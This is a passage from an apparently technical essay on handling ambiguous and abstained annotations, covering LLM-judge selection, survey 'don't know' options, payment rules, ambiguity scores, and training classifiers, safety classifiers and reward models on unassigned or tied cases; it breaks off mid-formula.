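Forcing a choice can greatly reduce agreement. Suppose a human and a judge both accept both answers on every item. When forced to choose, the human says "yes" 30% of the time and the judge says "yes" 70% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 42% of items, although their response sets are identical.

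We can compare that judge, A, with two others. Judge B also accepts both answers but picks "yes" 30% of the time, as the human does. Judge C accepts only "no" and treats none of the items as doubtful.

| Judge | Accepts | Says "yes" when forced | Agreement with the human's forced answers | Items with the same response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 70% | 42% | 100% |
| B | Both | 30% | 58% | 100% |
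| C | Only "no" | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The judge that never detects doubt gets the best score on borderline replies, because it always gives the human's most common answer. Even a small share of these replies can change which judge a company buys. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are borderline. Judge A matches the human on 97% of the 900 clear replies (873) and on 42 borderline ones, for a total of 915. Judge C matches on 95% of the clear replies (855) and on 70 borderline ones, for a total of 925. The company would choose judge C, even though it makes more mistakes on the clear replies and can't identify the borderline ones.

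Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing people's and judges' response sets instead of their forced answers. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat items that allow more than one answer. For example, a company that filters toxic comments may want to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading. It can't apply that policy if the judge gives only one answer for each comment.

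### What the experiments with LLM judges found

In the published version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including judgements of toxicity, factuality and relevance. The judge chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets, though the gap in a typical project should be smaller.

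An earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, describes a task of judging whether online comments were toxic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by agreement with forced human ratings, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were measured against the response sets instead, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with those of the human raters.

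The toxicity result depends on an assumption, because the people who rated those comments never gave response sets. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category. In an early draft that tested five models, Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some share of the people in that category would also have accepted "toxic", and tried several values for that share. They then measured how often each model's decision to filter a comment matched the human decision.

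| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Which judge is better changes somewhere between 20% and 30%, and nothing in the dataset shows which figure is right. If only the human ratings change with the assumption, as the draft's description suggests, Mistral Small's score could rise from 6% to 100% only if it marked at least about 94% of the comments toxic. Such a judge is the best choice only if people found "toxic" reasonable for nearly every comment, which seems unlikely. The example is good evidence that forced labels can't settle which judge is better, but weaker evidence that Mistral Small was the better judge.

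The draft also reports simulations in which Guerdan and colleagues generated the response sets themselves and so knew them. Judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified task did as well as judges chosen with three ratings per item on a task without a "maybe" option. Random rater errors did less damage than differences in how humans and judges pick when they accept both answers. Errors in the human ratings affect every judge's score similarly, so they tend not to change the ranking, but each judge has its own way of picking, which can change it. The simulations drew the response sets at random, so on average a third of raters accepted both answers. Doubt is rarer in most real projects, so the effects should be smaller there.

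### Whether "unsure" invites people to stop thinking

The objection that annotators will use an abstain button to avoid work has a long history in survey research. Krosnick and colleagues examined it in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), using data from nine experiments in three household surveys. Removing the option would produce meaningless answers if it attracted only people with no opinion, but keeping it would lose real answers if it also attracted people who had an opinion and didn't want to work it out. They found that the least educated respondents were the most attracted to the option. The study persuaded many survey organisations to leave it out, because offering it seemed to shrink the sample without improving the answers.

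Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, point out that the interviews in that study took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone. They ran a new experiment online with 4,810 people in the United States. The survey asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, but offered a "don't know" option only to a randomly chosen group. People who saw the option answered fewer questions and were more confident in the answers they gave. The option made no difference to estimated support on some issues, and generally changed it by one to three percentage points on the others. The effects were mainly on issues that people knew little about, and among people who followed politics least.

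Elkjær and Wlezien expected people without an opinion to guess when they had no option to say so, which pulls a group's answers towards an even split. This could mislead a labelling team that compares groups of annotators. Suppose 80% of pharmacists call the paracetamol reply advice. Among patients, 60% have a view, and 80% of those also call it advice, while the other 40% guess. The share of all patients who call it advice is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The company might conclude that patients have a narrower idea of advice than pharmacists do, although patients with a view call the reply advice just as often.

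There is evidence for both sides of the dispute, since some people with opinions choose "don't know" and some people without them answer anyway. Elkjær and Wlezien also cite Berinsky, who found that people used "don't know" to avoid admitting socially unacceptable views on subjects such as racial integration. An annotator who privately thinks a slur is harmless might use "unsure" in the same way.

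A labelling team can check whether an annotator who abstains on "Take 400 mg now" had good reason to, whereas a pollster can't check whether a respondent truly has no view on the estate tax. So the survey evidence supports planting clear items, as described earlier, and explaining when to abstain, but it is weak evidence for removing the option to abstain. A team should also record skipped items separately from "unsure", because both groups in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment could leave any question blank.

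### Paying annotators to skip when unsure

Annotators paid per verdict lose money when they honestly abstain, but those paid per item can skip carelessly and still be paid. *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a payment rule for crowdworkers that avoids both problems. The employer chooses a confidence threshold T and mixes in gold questions, whose answers are already known. A correct answer to a gold question scores 1/T, skipping it scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. The worker's payment depends on the product of these scores, which the employer can scale and add to a fixed amount.

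The rule works because answering multiplies a worker's expected payment by p/T, where p is her confidence in the answer, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore pays more only when p is above T. If she answers, her best choice is the label she thinks is most likely to be correct.

With T at 0.5, each correct answer doubles the payment, which explains the paper's title. That threshold would be useless for the medicine replies, because there are only two labels and nobody can be less than 50% sure of the more likely one. If the company instead set T at 0.8, with three gold questions and a bonus of £1 multiplied by the scores, a correct answer would score 1.25.

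| Answers to the three gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three correct | £1.95 |
| Two correct, one skipped | £1.56 |
| One correct, two skipped | £1.25 |
| Three skipped | £1.00 |
| Any wrong | £0 |

If a worker is 70% sure of an answer, giving it would multiply her expected bonus by 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875, so she does better to skip. If she is 90% sure, answering would multiply it by 1.125, so she does better to answer. Since she can't tell which questions are gold, she has to apply this reasoning to all of them.

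The penalty is harsh. A careful annotator who gets 98% of clear replies right has about a 6% chance of losing the whole bonus with three gold questions, and about a 33% chance with twenty. The proof concerns expected payment, so a worker who hates to lose money may skip even when her confidence is well above the threshold. Adding a fixed payment and using only a few gold questions would reduce the risk to workers.

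A more serious problem for borderline cases is that the rule rewards workers for predicting the company's answer. An annotator may be sure that the labelling rule leaves the paracetamol reply open, but also 90% sure that a cautious company has put "advice" in its key. Her best choice is then to mark "advice". That is acceptable if her job is to apply the company's judgement, but it hides the gap in the labelling rule. If the company wants to know about such gaps, it can add the label "the rule fits both" and include a few gold questions for which that is the correct answer. Skipping can then still mean that the worker doesn't know.

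### A screen for the medicine replies

For the medicine replies, the company could use four buttons, with these instructions:

- **Advice.** The reply meets the rule's conditions for individual medical advice.
- **Not advice.** The reply does not meet them.
- **The rule fits both.** You know the rule and the facts, and a careful colleague could reasonably give either label.
- **I can't judge this.** You are missing something, such as an earlier message or what the medicine does. Say what it is.

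The third button, for borderline cases, makes the task fully specified in Guerdan and colleagues' sense, as long as annotators use the fourth when they lack information. Each button should come with two or three examples. The examples for the third should include at least one reply close to each of the two labels, so that annotators don't use it only for perfectly balanced cases.

After someone chooses "The rule fits both", the screen can ask which label they would give if they had to choose. If the team stores this answer in a separate column, it has both a response set and a forced label from the same person for the same reply, which forced labels alone can't supply. If 30 of 100 such answers are "advice", the team can estimate that annotators who accept both labels pick "advice" about 30% of the time when they have to choose, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. It can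 also ask an LLM judge the same two questions and see whether its picks differ. The extra question adds a click, which may tempt impatient annotators to give a plain verdict instead. The team also has to keep the second answer out of the final label, or the label will be a forced choice again.

Many labelling tools fill in a model's suggested label for the annotator to confirm. A second experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues gives a reason to switch this off for doubtful items. They asked 108 people to sort the laptop and jacket phrases using software that showed suggestions the researchers secretly controlled. The suggestions for clear phrases were always correct. Participants who saw correct suggestions for the ambiguous phrases sorted 76% of them correctly, compared with 69% for those who saw no suggestions and 42% for those who saw wrong ones. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27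 points, while the 7-point gain from correct ones was not statistically significant. About half of the people who saw suggestions said that these had not influenced them, so asking annotators is not a reliable way to find out whether a tool is influencing their labels.

The phrases had correct answers because the shoppers had said what they wanted. The paracetamol reply may have no correct answer, in which case a suggestion could lead every annotator to the same label without anyone making a detectable mistake.

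### Scoring how ambiguous an item is

Once several people have labelled an item, the team needs a way to rank items for review that takes account of both abstentions and disagreements. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, define an item's ambiguity as the probability that an annotator says the item can't be solved or, if the annotator does give a label, that a second annotator who also gives a label chooses a different one. In symbols,

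amb = 1 − (Σ qₖ²) / (1 − q_cs),

where qₖ is the share of annotators who give label k, the sum runs over all the labels, and q_cs is the share who answer "can't solve". If everyone answers "can't solve", the ambiguity is 1.

Suppose that, of ten annotators labelling the paracetamol reply, five say "advice", three say "not advice" and two say "can't solve". The squared shares of the two labels sum to 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. Dividing by 0.8, the share of annotators who gave a label, gives 0.425, so the ambiguity is 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. The definition gives the same result. The chance of "can't solve" is 0.2. Among the eight annotators who gave a label, the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, so two random answers differ with probability 1 − (0.625² + 0.375²), or about 0.469. Multiplying that by 0.8 and adding 0.2 gives 0.575.

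With two labels and no abstentions, an even split scores only 0.5 on this measure, because a second annotator still agrees with the first half the time. Klugmann and Kondermann therefore offer a modified version that rescales the disagreement so that an even split scores 1. For two labels it equals 2 × amb − q_cs. But this version rises quickly, and an item on which 80% of annotators agree already scores 0.64.

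| Answers from ten annotators | Ambiguity | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "not advice" | 0 | 0 |
| 8 "not advice", 2 "can't solve" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 "not advice", 2 "advice" | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 5 "advice", 5 "not advice" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 "advice", 3 "not advice", 2 "can't solve" | 0.575 | 0.95 |
| 10 "can't solve" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two versions rank the even split and the paracetamol reply in opposite orders, so a team that can review only a few items should decide which kind it wants to see first. Both versions count two dissenting votes as more ambiguity than two abstentions. That is reasonable if abstentions are sometimes careless, but less so if the annotators are experts who rarely abstain.

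The measure doesn't account for differences between annotators, so an annotator who abstains on a quarter of all her items will raise the score of every item she sees, however clear it is. Like a soft label, the measure also doesn't show how sure the annotators were.

Small panels are also a problem because three people who all say "not advice" give a score of 0, even for a reply that a tenth of annotators would call advice. Klugmann and Kondermann address this by starting with a prior distribution over the possible shares of answers and updating it with the answers received. With a prior that treats all shares as equally likely, three unanimous answers give an expected ambiguity of about 0.39, mostly because of the prior. For the ten answers about the paracetamol reply, the estimate is 0.57 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A ranking based on three answers per item is therefore only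 a rough guide, and the team should not read much into small differences even with ten answers.

### Monitoring abstentions while the work goes on

An abstention rate for the whole project doesn't show whether the problem comes from the annotators or the rule, so the team has to calculate the rate for each annotator on each topic. In this invented example, three annotators each reviewed 100 randomly assigned replies per topic.

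| Abstentions per 100 replies | Doses | Side effects | Interactions between medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 5 | 28 |
| Annotator 2 | 6 | 5 | 31 |
| Annotator 3 | 24 | 22 | 45 |

All three annotators abstain far more on interactions, so the rule probably leaves some of those cases unresolved, and talking to one annotator won't fix that. Annotator 3 abstains 14 to 20 points more than the others on every topic. She may be careless or badly trained, or she may have noticed problems that the others missed. The team can find out by checking her answers to the planted clear replies and reading a few of her reasons. The difference between 4 and 6 on doses could easily be due to chance.

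When abstention rates fall, annotators may be learning the rule, or they may have noticed that the policy lead dislikes extra reviews. The team can tell which by mixing in some replies that it has already agreed to leave unassigned. Annotators who have learned the rule will still abstain on those.

To check whether each annotator's standard is stable, the team can show annotators 5% of the replies again a few weeks later, without telling them, and count matching answers, opposite verdicts, and changes between a verdict and an abstention. Changes to or from an abstention will probably outnumber opposite verdicts, since Dsouza and Kovatchev's students switched between a preference and "none" more than twice as often as they reversed a preference. An opposite verdict on a clear reply is a mistake and a reason to retrain the annotator. On a borderline reply, it may show only that the annotator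 is now using a different threshold, and a ruling will help more than retraining.

### Adjudication and revising the rule

Someone with the authority to interpret the rule then has to decide how to label the replies that annotators flagged, and should do so before seeing the annotators' labels or any model's suggestion. Papenmeier et al. tested suggestions from software, not from colleagues, but there is no reason to expect an unsure reader to be immune to colleagues' suggestions.

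The adjudicator can respond to a flagged reply in three ways. She can decide that the rule already settles it, make a new ruling that adds to the rule, or leave the reply unassigned, perhaps because the company hasn't decided what it wants. The team should record which she did, because the first calls for training the annotators with an example and the second for changing the instructions.

A group of similar rulings can support a new rule, but a single ruling is a poor basis for one. Suppose the policy lead rules on 100 replies, and 35 tell the user what people on the same tablets usually do. She marks 33 of these "advice", and the other two only describe a risk and name no alternative medicine. She might then add this sentence to the instructions: "A reply is advice if it points to a particular medicine by saying what people with the same condition or on the same medicine as the user usually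 take."

She should test the sentence on new replies before adopting it, because she wrote it to fit the 35 that prompted it. She could give 50 fresh replies of the same type to two annotators who haven't seen her rulings, and rule on the 50 herself without seeing their answers. If the annotators now rarely abstain and usually match her, the sentence works. If they abstain less but often disagree with her, it has only made them more confident, and she should rewrite it. The sentence may also create new doubtful cases, such as a reply about what "people your age" usually take.

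A change to the rule also affects labels the team has already collected. Some replies that annotators marked "not advice" may now count as advice, and the policy lead never saw them because nobody flagged them. The team should store the version of the rule with every label, search the older replies for the new pattern and relabel the matches. If it can't relabel them, it can report results separately for each version, since a rise in the share of advice after the change may come from the new sentence rather than a change in the chatbot's behaviour.

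## Training a classifier on data with unassigned cases

Suppose the medicine company wants a classifier to check each reply before the chatbot sends it. It has 300 replies labelled "advice", 600 labelled "not advice" and 100 that its annotators left blank. A standard training procedure needs a label for every example, so the company has to decide what to do with the blanks.

### What each treatment teaches the classifier

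A classifier of this kind gives each reply a probability p of being advice. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one reply is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label, 1 for "advice" and 0 for "not advice". A label of 1 pushes up the scores of replies with similar wording, and a label of 0 pushes them down. The push is stronger the further p is from y.

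If the company drops a reply left blank, that reply adds no penalty and has no effect on training. Recoding the blanks as "advice" or "not advice" has the same effect as forced choice. With a soft label of 0.5, the penalty is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pulls a score of 0.9 down and a score of 0.2 up. The company can also train the classifier to predict "unassigned" as a third class, or ask the policy lead to rule on the blanks.

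| Treatment of the 100 blanks | What the paracetamol reply teaches | Share of "advice" in training |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nothing | 300/900 = 33% |
| Recode as "advice" | Score such replies high | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Recode as "not advice" | Score such replies low | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Soft label of 0.5 | Score such replies near 0.5 | 350/1,000 = 35% |
| Third class | Expect annotators to abstain on such replies | 30%, plus 10% unassigned |
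| Adjudicate, with 60 ruled "advice" | Follow the policy lead | 360/1,000 = 36% |

The share of positive labels matters because a classifier's scores tend to reflect it. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the average score on the training examples normally equals that share. Two methods can still produce similar shares while treating the hard cases differently. Dropping the blanks gives a share of 33% and assigning them a soft label of 0.5 gives 35%, but only the soft label lets the classifier learn from the paracetamol reply.

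A soft label of 0.5 is also a guess about how the policy lead would rule. If she has time to rule on only 20 randomly chosen blanks and calls 14 of them advice, the company can give the other 80 a soft label of 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. But 0.7 is an average. If she would always call replies about interactions advice and never those about side effects, 0.7 is wrong for both groups, so she should check whether her rulings differ by topic.

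A classifier trained with a third class for unassigned cases can mark new cases as doubtful. Suppose it gives a reply 0.3 for "advice", 0.2 for "not advice" and 0.5 for "unassigned". The company can send the reply to a person. If it needs an automatic verdict, it can instead ignore the third class and rescale the other two, which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 for "advice". Schuster distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is an outlier, unlike the training data. A third class trained on borderline replies helps with ambiguity, but a reply in a language that the training data didn't include could still get a confident verdict.

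### The selection problem

Dropping unassigned cases is the simplest treatment, and its main risk is that the remaining replies are not a fair sample. In *CheXpert*, a study of chest X-rays, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) likened dropping uncertain labels to a statistical method that deletes every case with a missing value. They warned that it can bias a model unless the cases are missing completely at random, meaning that every case is equally likely to be missing. Abstentions usually don't meet that condition, because annotators abstain more on borderline cases.

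Under a weaker condition, called missing at random, the chance of a blank may depend on the classifier's input, such as the wording of the reply, but not on the label once that input is fixed. Abstentions can fail this condition too. In the earlier example, only annotators who leaned towards "not advice" abstained, which inflated the share of "advice". Collecting more labels in the same way would reduce the uncertainty in that estimate but not its bias.

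Even if the weaker condition holds, there may be too few labels near the border. Suppose the company could score every reply from 0 to 10 for how personal it is. The clear cases of "not advice" score below 4, the clear cases of "advice" score above 6, and the 100 blanks are spread evenly between. If the company drops the blanks, any cut-off between 4 and 6 fits the remaining 900 replies perfectly. Training might settle on 5, though the data fit 4.2 or 5.8 equally well. If the policy lead would draw the line at 4.5, a cut-off of 5 lets through the 25 replies between 4.5 and 5, and this error doesn't show up on the 900 clear replies because the classifier gets them all right. If she labelled ten evenly spaced blanks, she would narrow the possible cut-offs to a range about 0.2 wide.

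Abstentions are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. In the invented monitoring figures, annotators abstained far more often on interactions between medicines than on doses. Dropping the unlabelled cases would therefore leave the classifier with fewer examples about interactions, including the difficult ones it most needs.

A study of pedestrian detection found this effect. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, trained a detector on street scenes from a dataset called EuroCity Persons. They trained it once on all the data and once without the most ambiguous instances. They measured ambiguity from answers to the question "Is this a human being?", with the options yes, no and can't tell:

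α = 1 − (share who gave a verdict) × |2 × (share of "yes" among verdicts) − 1|.

If five annotators say yes, three say no and two can't tell, α is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. The researchers removed instances with α of 0.65 or more. When nobody abstains, these are the instances with a majority smaller than about 68%. EuroCity Persons has only one label per instance, so the researchers used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered.

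Removing these instances raised precision, the share of reported pedestrians that were real, and slightly lowered recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector reported. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, rose. The improvement held whether or not the test set included ambiguous instances. But the detector trained on all the data did better on heavily occluded people, such as someone mostly hidden behind a car. Occluded people are more often ambiguous, so a disproportionate number of them were removed.

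The gain in precision is also hard to interpret. A person removed from the annotations still appears in the image, and unless training masks that area, the detector learns to treat it as background. Removal then has the same effect as labelling the person "not a pedestrian", which would also raise precision and lower recall. For a car, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a shadow, so the higher F1 alone doesn't justify preferring the pruned data. Schwirten and colleagues recommend checking which kinds of instance are overrepresented among the ambiguous ones before removing any.

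Dropping unlabelled items is fairly safe if they were left blank for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a worker's shift ending. It is also safe to discard one annotator's abstention if others have labelled the same item or many similar ones. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* found that small labelling programs produced more accurate combined labels when they could abstain. A classifier trained on those labels also improved. Its F1 score, averaged over five runs, rose from 0.782 to 0.870 on YouTube comments, from 0.796 to 0.827 on news articles and from 0.596 to 0.617 on financial comments. Every item still got a label from at least one program, so these gains support letting individual labellers abstain, but not dropping items that nobody labelled.

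Abstentions can still distort a vote. One comment thanked two technology stocks for "a nice reversal", and the correct label was "positive", but most of the programs abstained or voted "neutral", and the combined label was "neutral". A team that combines labels should look separately at items where only a few labellers gave a verdict.

### Recoding and soft labels in chest X-rays

Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of handling uncertain labels when training on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program used the radiologists' reports to label each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. "Uncertain" covered both a radiologist's doubt, as in "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema", and ambiguous phrases such as "heart size is stable", which fits a normal heart or an enlarged one. Uncertain labels were common. For consolidation,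 in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of studies were uncertain and only 6.8% were positive.

The researchers tried dropping the uncertain labels, recoding them as positive, recoding them as negative, and treating them as a third class. They also tried self-training, where they trained a model on the certain labels and used its predicted probabilities as soft labels for the uncertain cases. They tested the resulting classifiers on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. The scores below are AUC values, which give the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

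| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Recode as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Recode as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

Irvin and colleagues tested whether the best treatment beat the worst for each of five findings. The difference was statistically significant only for atelectasis, where recoding as positive did best, and cardiomegaly, where the third class did. These two results are less secure than they look, because the researchers chose the best and worst treatments using the same 200 studies on which they tested the difference. For consolidation, where the difference wasn't significant, the researchers describe recoding as negative as the best treatment in the text,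 although self-training scored slightly higher in their table.

Irvin and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" is usually naming the most likely finding, which would explain why recoding uncertain atelectasis labels as positive worked. Reports often say "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labelling program marked both as uncertain. When the panel of radiologists looked at such images, it often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not, so the same phrase called for recoding atelectasis as positive and consolidation as negative.

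Many of the uncertain cardiomegaly cases, by contrast, were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". The researchers think that dropping them left the classifier poorly prepared for hard cases, and that adding a third class taught it to tell borderline hearts from clear ones. These explanations came after the results, but they suggest that the medicine company should find out what its blanks mean on each topic before recoding them all the same way.

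A later paper, *A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis from chest x-ray images* (2021), gave the uncertain findings in CheXpert a soft label of 0.5. AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on four findings and fell by 0.01 on cardiomegaly, compared with the usual approach of dropping the uncertain findings. Those changes are small beside the 95% confidence intervals in the original study, which extend roughly 0.03 to 0.06 on either side of each score. These results don't show that 0.5 is a better default than dropping, though using it doesn't seem to do much harm.

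### Middle labels in safety classifiers

Companies use safety classifiers to find harmful content in chatbot prompts and responses. Several recent classifiers have a middle label. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, introduced "Needs Caution" so that annotators didn't have to call ambiguous content unsafe, which would block it. They then trained two versions of the same classifier, a defensive one that counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a permissive one that counted it as safe.

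| Benchmark | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Their own test set | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs, while F1 combines them at a single cut-off. The two versions have almost the same AUPRC, so they seem to rank content from safe to unsafe about equally well. Recoding the middle label seems mainly to have moved the point at which the classifier calls something unsafe. A company in this position could probably train one classifier and adjust its cut-off later, instead of deciding how to treat the middle label before training.

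A team needs to know why annotators used such a label before training on it. *Aegis2.0* (2025) told its annotators to choose "Needs Caution" if they weren't sure whether a text was toxic, or if the context was insufficient. Only some of these doubts come from a borderline case. Building a borderline class from annotators' disagreements has the same drawback. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that disagreements involved mistakes about the task (such as judging an unsafe prompt when asked about the response), gaps in the policy, and differences in values. If all three go into one class, the classifier learns to treat some clear cases as borderline because annotators misread them.

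The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to create a middle label without asking anyone to abstain. It defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is judging it. Such examples were scarce, so the developers split their training data in half. On each half they trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, and they used both models to label the other half. Any item on which the two conflicted became "controversial". (The report is inconsistent about which proportion produced which model. Its own preliminary experiment suggests that extra safe examples produce the lenient one.)

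This method finds items whose label depends on how the team trained the model, much as Huang used yes-or-no questions to find dilemmas on which a model's answer changed depending on how they were presented. These items are probably near the border. But an item's label can also change because the models handle slang badly, or stay the same even though people disagree about the item. The method therefore measures something narrower than the definition of "controversial" suggests.

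The developers also trained a version without the middle label and compared F1 scores. The averages below cover the report's seven prompt benchmarks.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels only | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| "Controversial" counts as unsafe | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| "Controversial" counts as safe | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
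| Better of the two for each benchmark | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

The middle label improved the average by 3.6 points, but only if someone chose whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe for each benchmark after seeing the scores. Using either reading throughout did slightly worse than the two-label classifier. On the seven benchmarks for responses, always counting "controversial" as unsafe gained about one point. The larger gain is real, because a company that knows its policy is lenient can choose the lenient reading in advance. But it measures the value of being able to adjust the classifier to a policy, and the two-label version in the comparison had no adjustable cut-off.

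In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether adjusting the cut-off is enough to adapt a classifier to different policies. They built a benchmark with five levels of severity and three policies. The strict policy allows only benign content, the loose one forbids only the two most severe levels, and the moderate one lies between. Even with a cut-off chosen for each policy on separate examples, existing classifiers did much better under some policies than others. Qwen3Guard's F1 score for prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

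Part of that drop comes from the benchmark's design. Half of its items are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the four other levels, so 50% of items are unsafe under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 score of 0.90 under the strict policy and 0.82 under the loose one, a fall of 9% with no change in its error rates. The rest of the drop may reflect a real weakness, since training on safe and unsafe labels gives a classifier little information about how to rank degrees of harm.

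Ding and colleagues' classifier gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and the company sets the cut-off to suit its policy. They report that it is more accurate and more stable across the three policies. To produce the training scores, a language model scored items against a rubric, and the researchers then adjusted the scores to fit the existing safe or unsafe labels. Suppose safe items had to score between 0 and 40 and unsafe items between 40 and 100 (invented ranges). If an earlier annotator, forced to choose, had called one borderline item safe and an equally borderline one unsafe, their raw scores of 50 would become 20 and 70. The researchers found that the adjustment improved agreement with human annotators overall, but on borderline items it can reintroduce the forced choice that the scale was meant to replace.

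### What an abstention can teach

The methods so far either ignore the abstention or replace it with a label. The abstention itself may be evidence, depending on why the labeller abstained.

In *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that chooses which items to send to a labeller who may decline to answer. The learner keeps one set of probabilities for the possible classification rules and another for the possible patterns of abstention, and treats the two as independent. A label changes both sets, because it also shows that the labeller was willing to answer, while an abstention changes only the second.

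Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that an annotator abstains on 5% of all replies, or on 30% of replies about interactions and 5% of the rest. After one abstention on a reply about interactions, the second possibility is six times as likely as the first (30%/5%). The learner can then ask this annotator about other subjects, but the abstention gives it no information about whether the reply is advice.

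Nguyen and colleagues' approach suits labellers who abstain because they lack knowledge. They mention crowdworkers who have expertise only in some areas, and labels lost to data corruption. They prove that their main method achieves on average at least 63% of the best possible score on their measure of progress. However, the measure rewards learning the labeller's habits as well as the classification. Among items whose two possible labels seem equally likely, the method chooses one with a one-in-three chance of an abstention over one that is sure to get a label. A company that only needs a good classifier may not want to pay to learn the labeller's habits.

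The independence assumption is wrong for annotators who know the facts and abstain because the rule doesn't decide the case. Their abstentions show where the border is. Learning theorists call a labeller a "consistently ignorant teacher" if the verdicts they give never settle a case they left blank. An annotator who marks one reply "advice" and leaves blank another that is more personal in every relevant way isn't consistent, because the first verdict settles the second case. When the teacher is consistent, the learner's job is to reproduce all three responses, including the blanks, rather than guess a label for each blank.

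With such a labeller, abstentions can save a lot of work. Suppose the company has ranked its 1,000 replies from least to most like advice, so that replies 1 to 600 are "not advice", 601 to 700 are borderline and 701 to 1,000 are "advice". To find where "not advice" stops, it asks about reply 500, then goes halfway up or down depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions are enough for this, and ten more will find where "advice" starts. An annotator under forced choice would have to guess on the borderline replies, so the same search would end at an arbitrary point among them and wouldn't show how many there were.

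The method fails if the annotator abstains on an easy reply. Suppose the company is looking for the start of "advice", and the annotator, distracted, skips reply 750, a clear case. The search moves higher, and the mistake doesn't show in the later answers. It ends at reply 751, so 50 clear cases of advice now count as borderline. Asking the same person again may not help, so asking a second annotator is safer. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish models in which a learner can repeat a question until it gets a label from models like theirs, in which the labeller's response to an item stays the same.

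Real annotators are somewhere between these extremes. If the rates from the consumer complaints data carry over, one annotator would abstain on 17 of the 100 borderline replies and 25 of the 900 clear ones. An abstention would then raise the chance that a reply is borderline from 10% to 17/42, or about 40%, while a verdict would lower it only to about 9%. The company would therefore learn much more about where the border is from an abstention than from a verdict. If the annotator abstained equally often on both kinds of reply, the company would learn nothing about the border from a blank. If she mostly skipped long replies because they were tedious, a blank could even lower the chance that a reply is borderline.

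The company can measure this with the clear and borderline replies it planted. At the rates above, the rule settles most of the 42 blanks, so the company would do better to have the policy lead decide them than to give them all a soft label of 0.5 or put them all in a third class. It would then use the third class only for those she leaves open.

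## Training a reward model on ties and unassigned pairs

A classifier learns from labels on single replies, but a reward model usually learns from comparisons, so its borderline cases include pairs in which annotators see no winner. The usual training formula doesn't allow for ties, so a team that lets annotators report them has to drop them, turn them into something else or change the formula.

### The standard formula and two ways to add ties

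The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the gap between two responses is d = r_A − r_B. The chance that an annotator prefers response A is

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(d),

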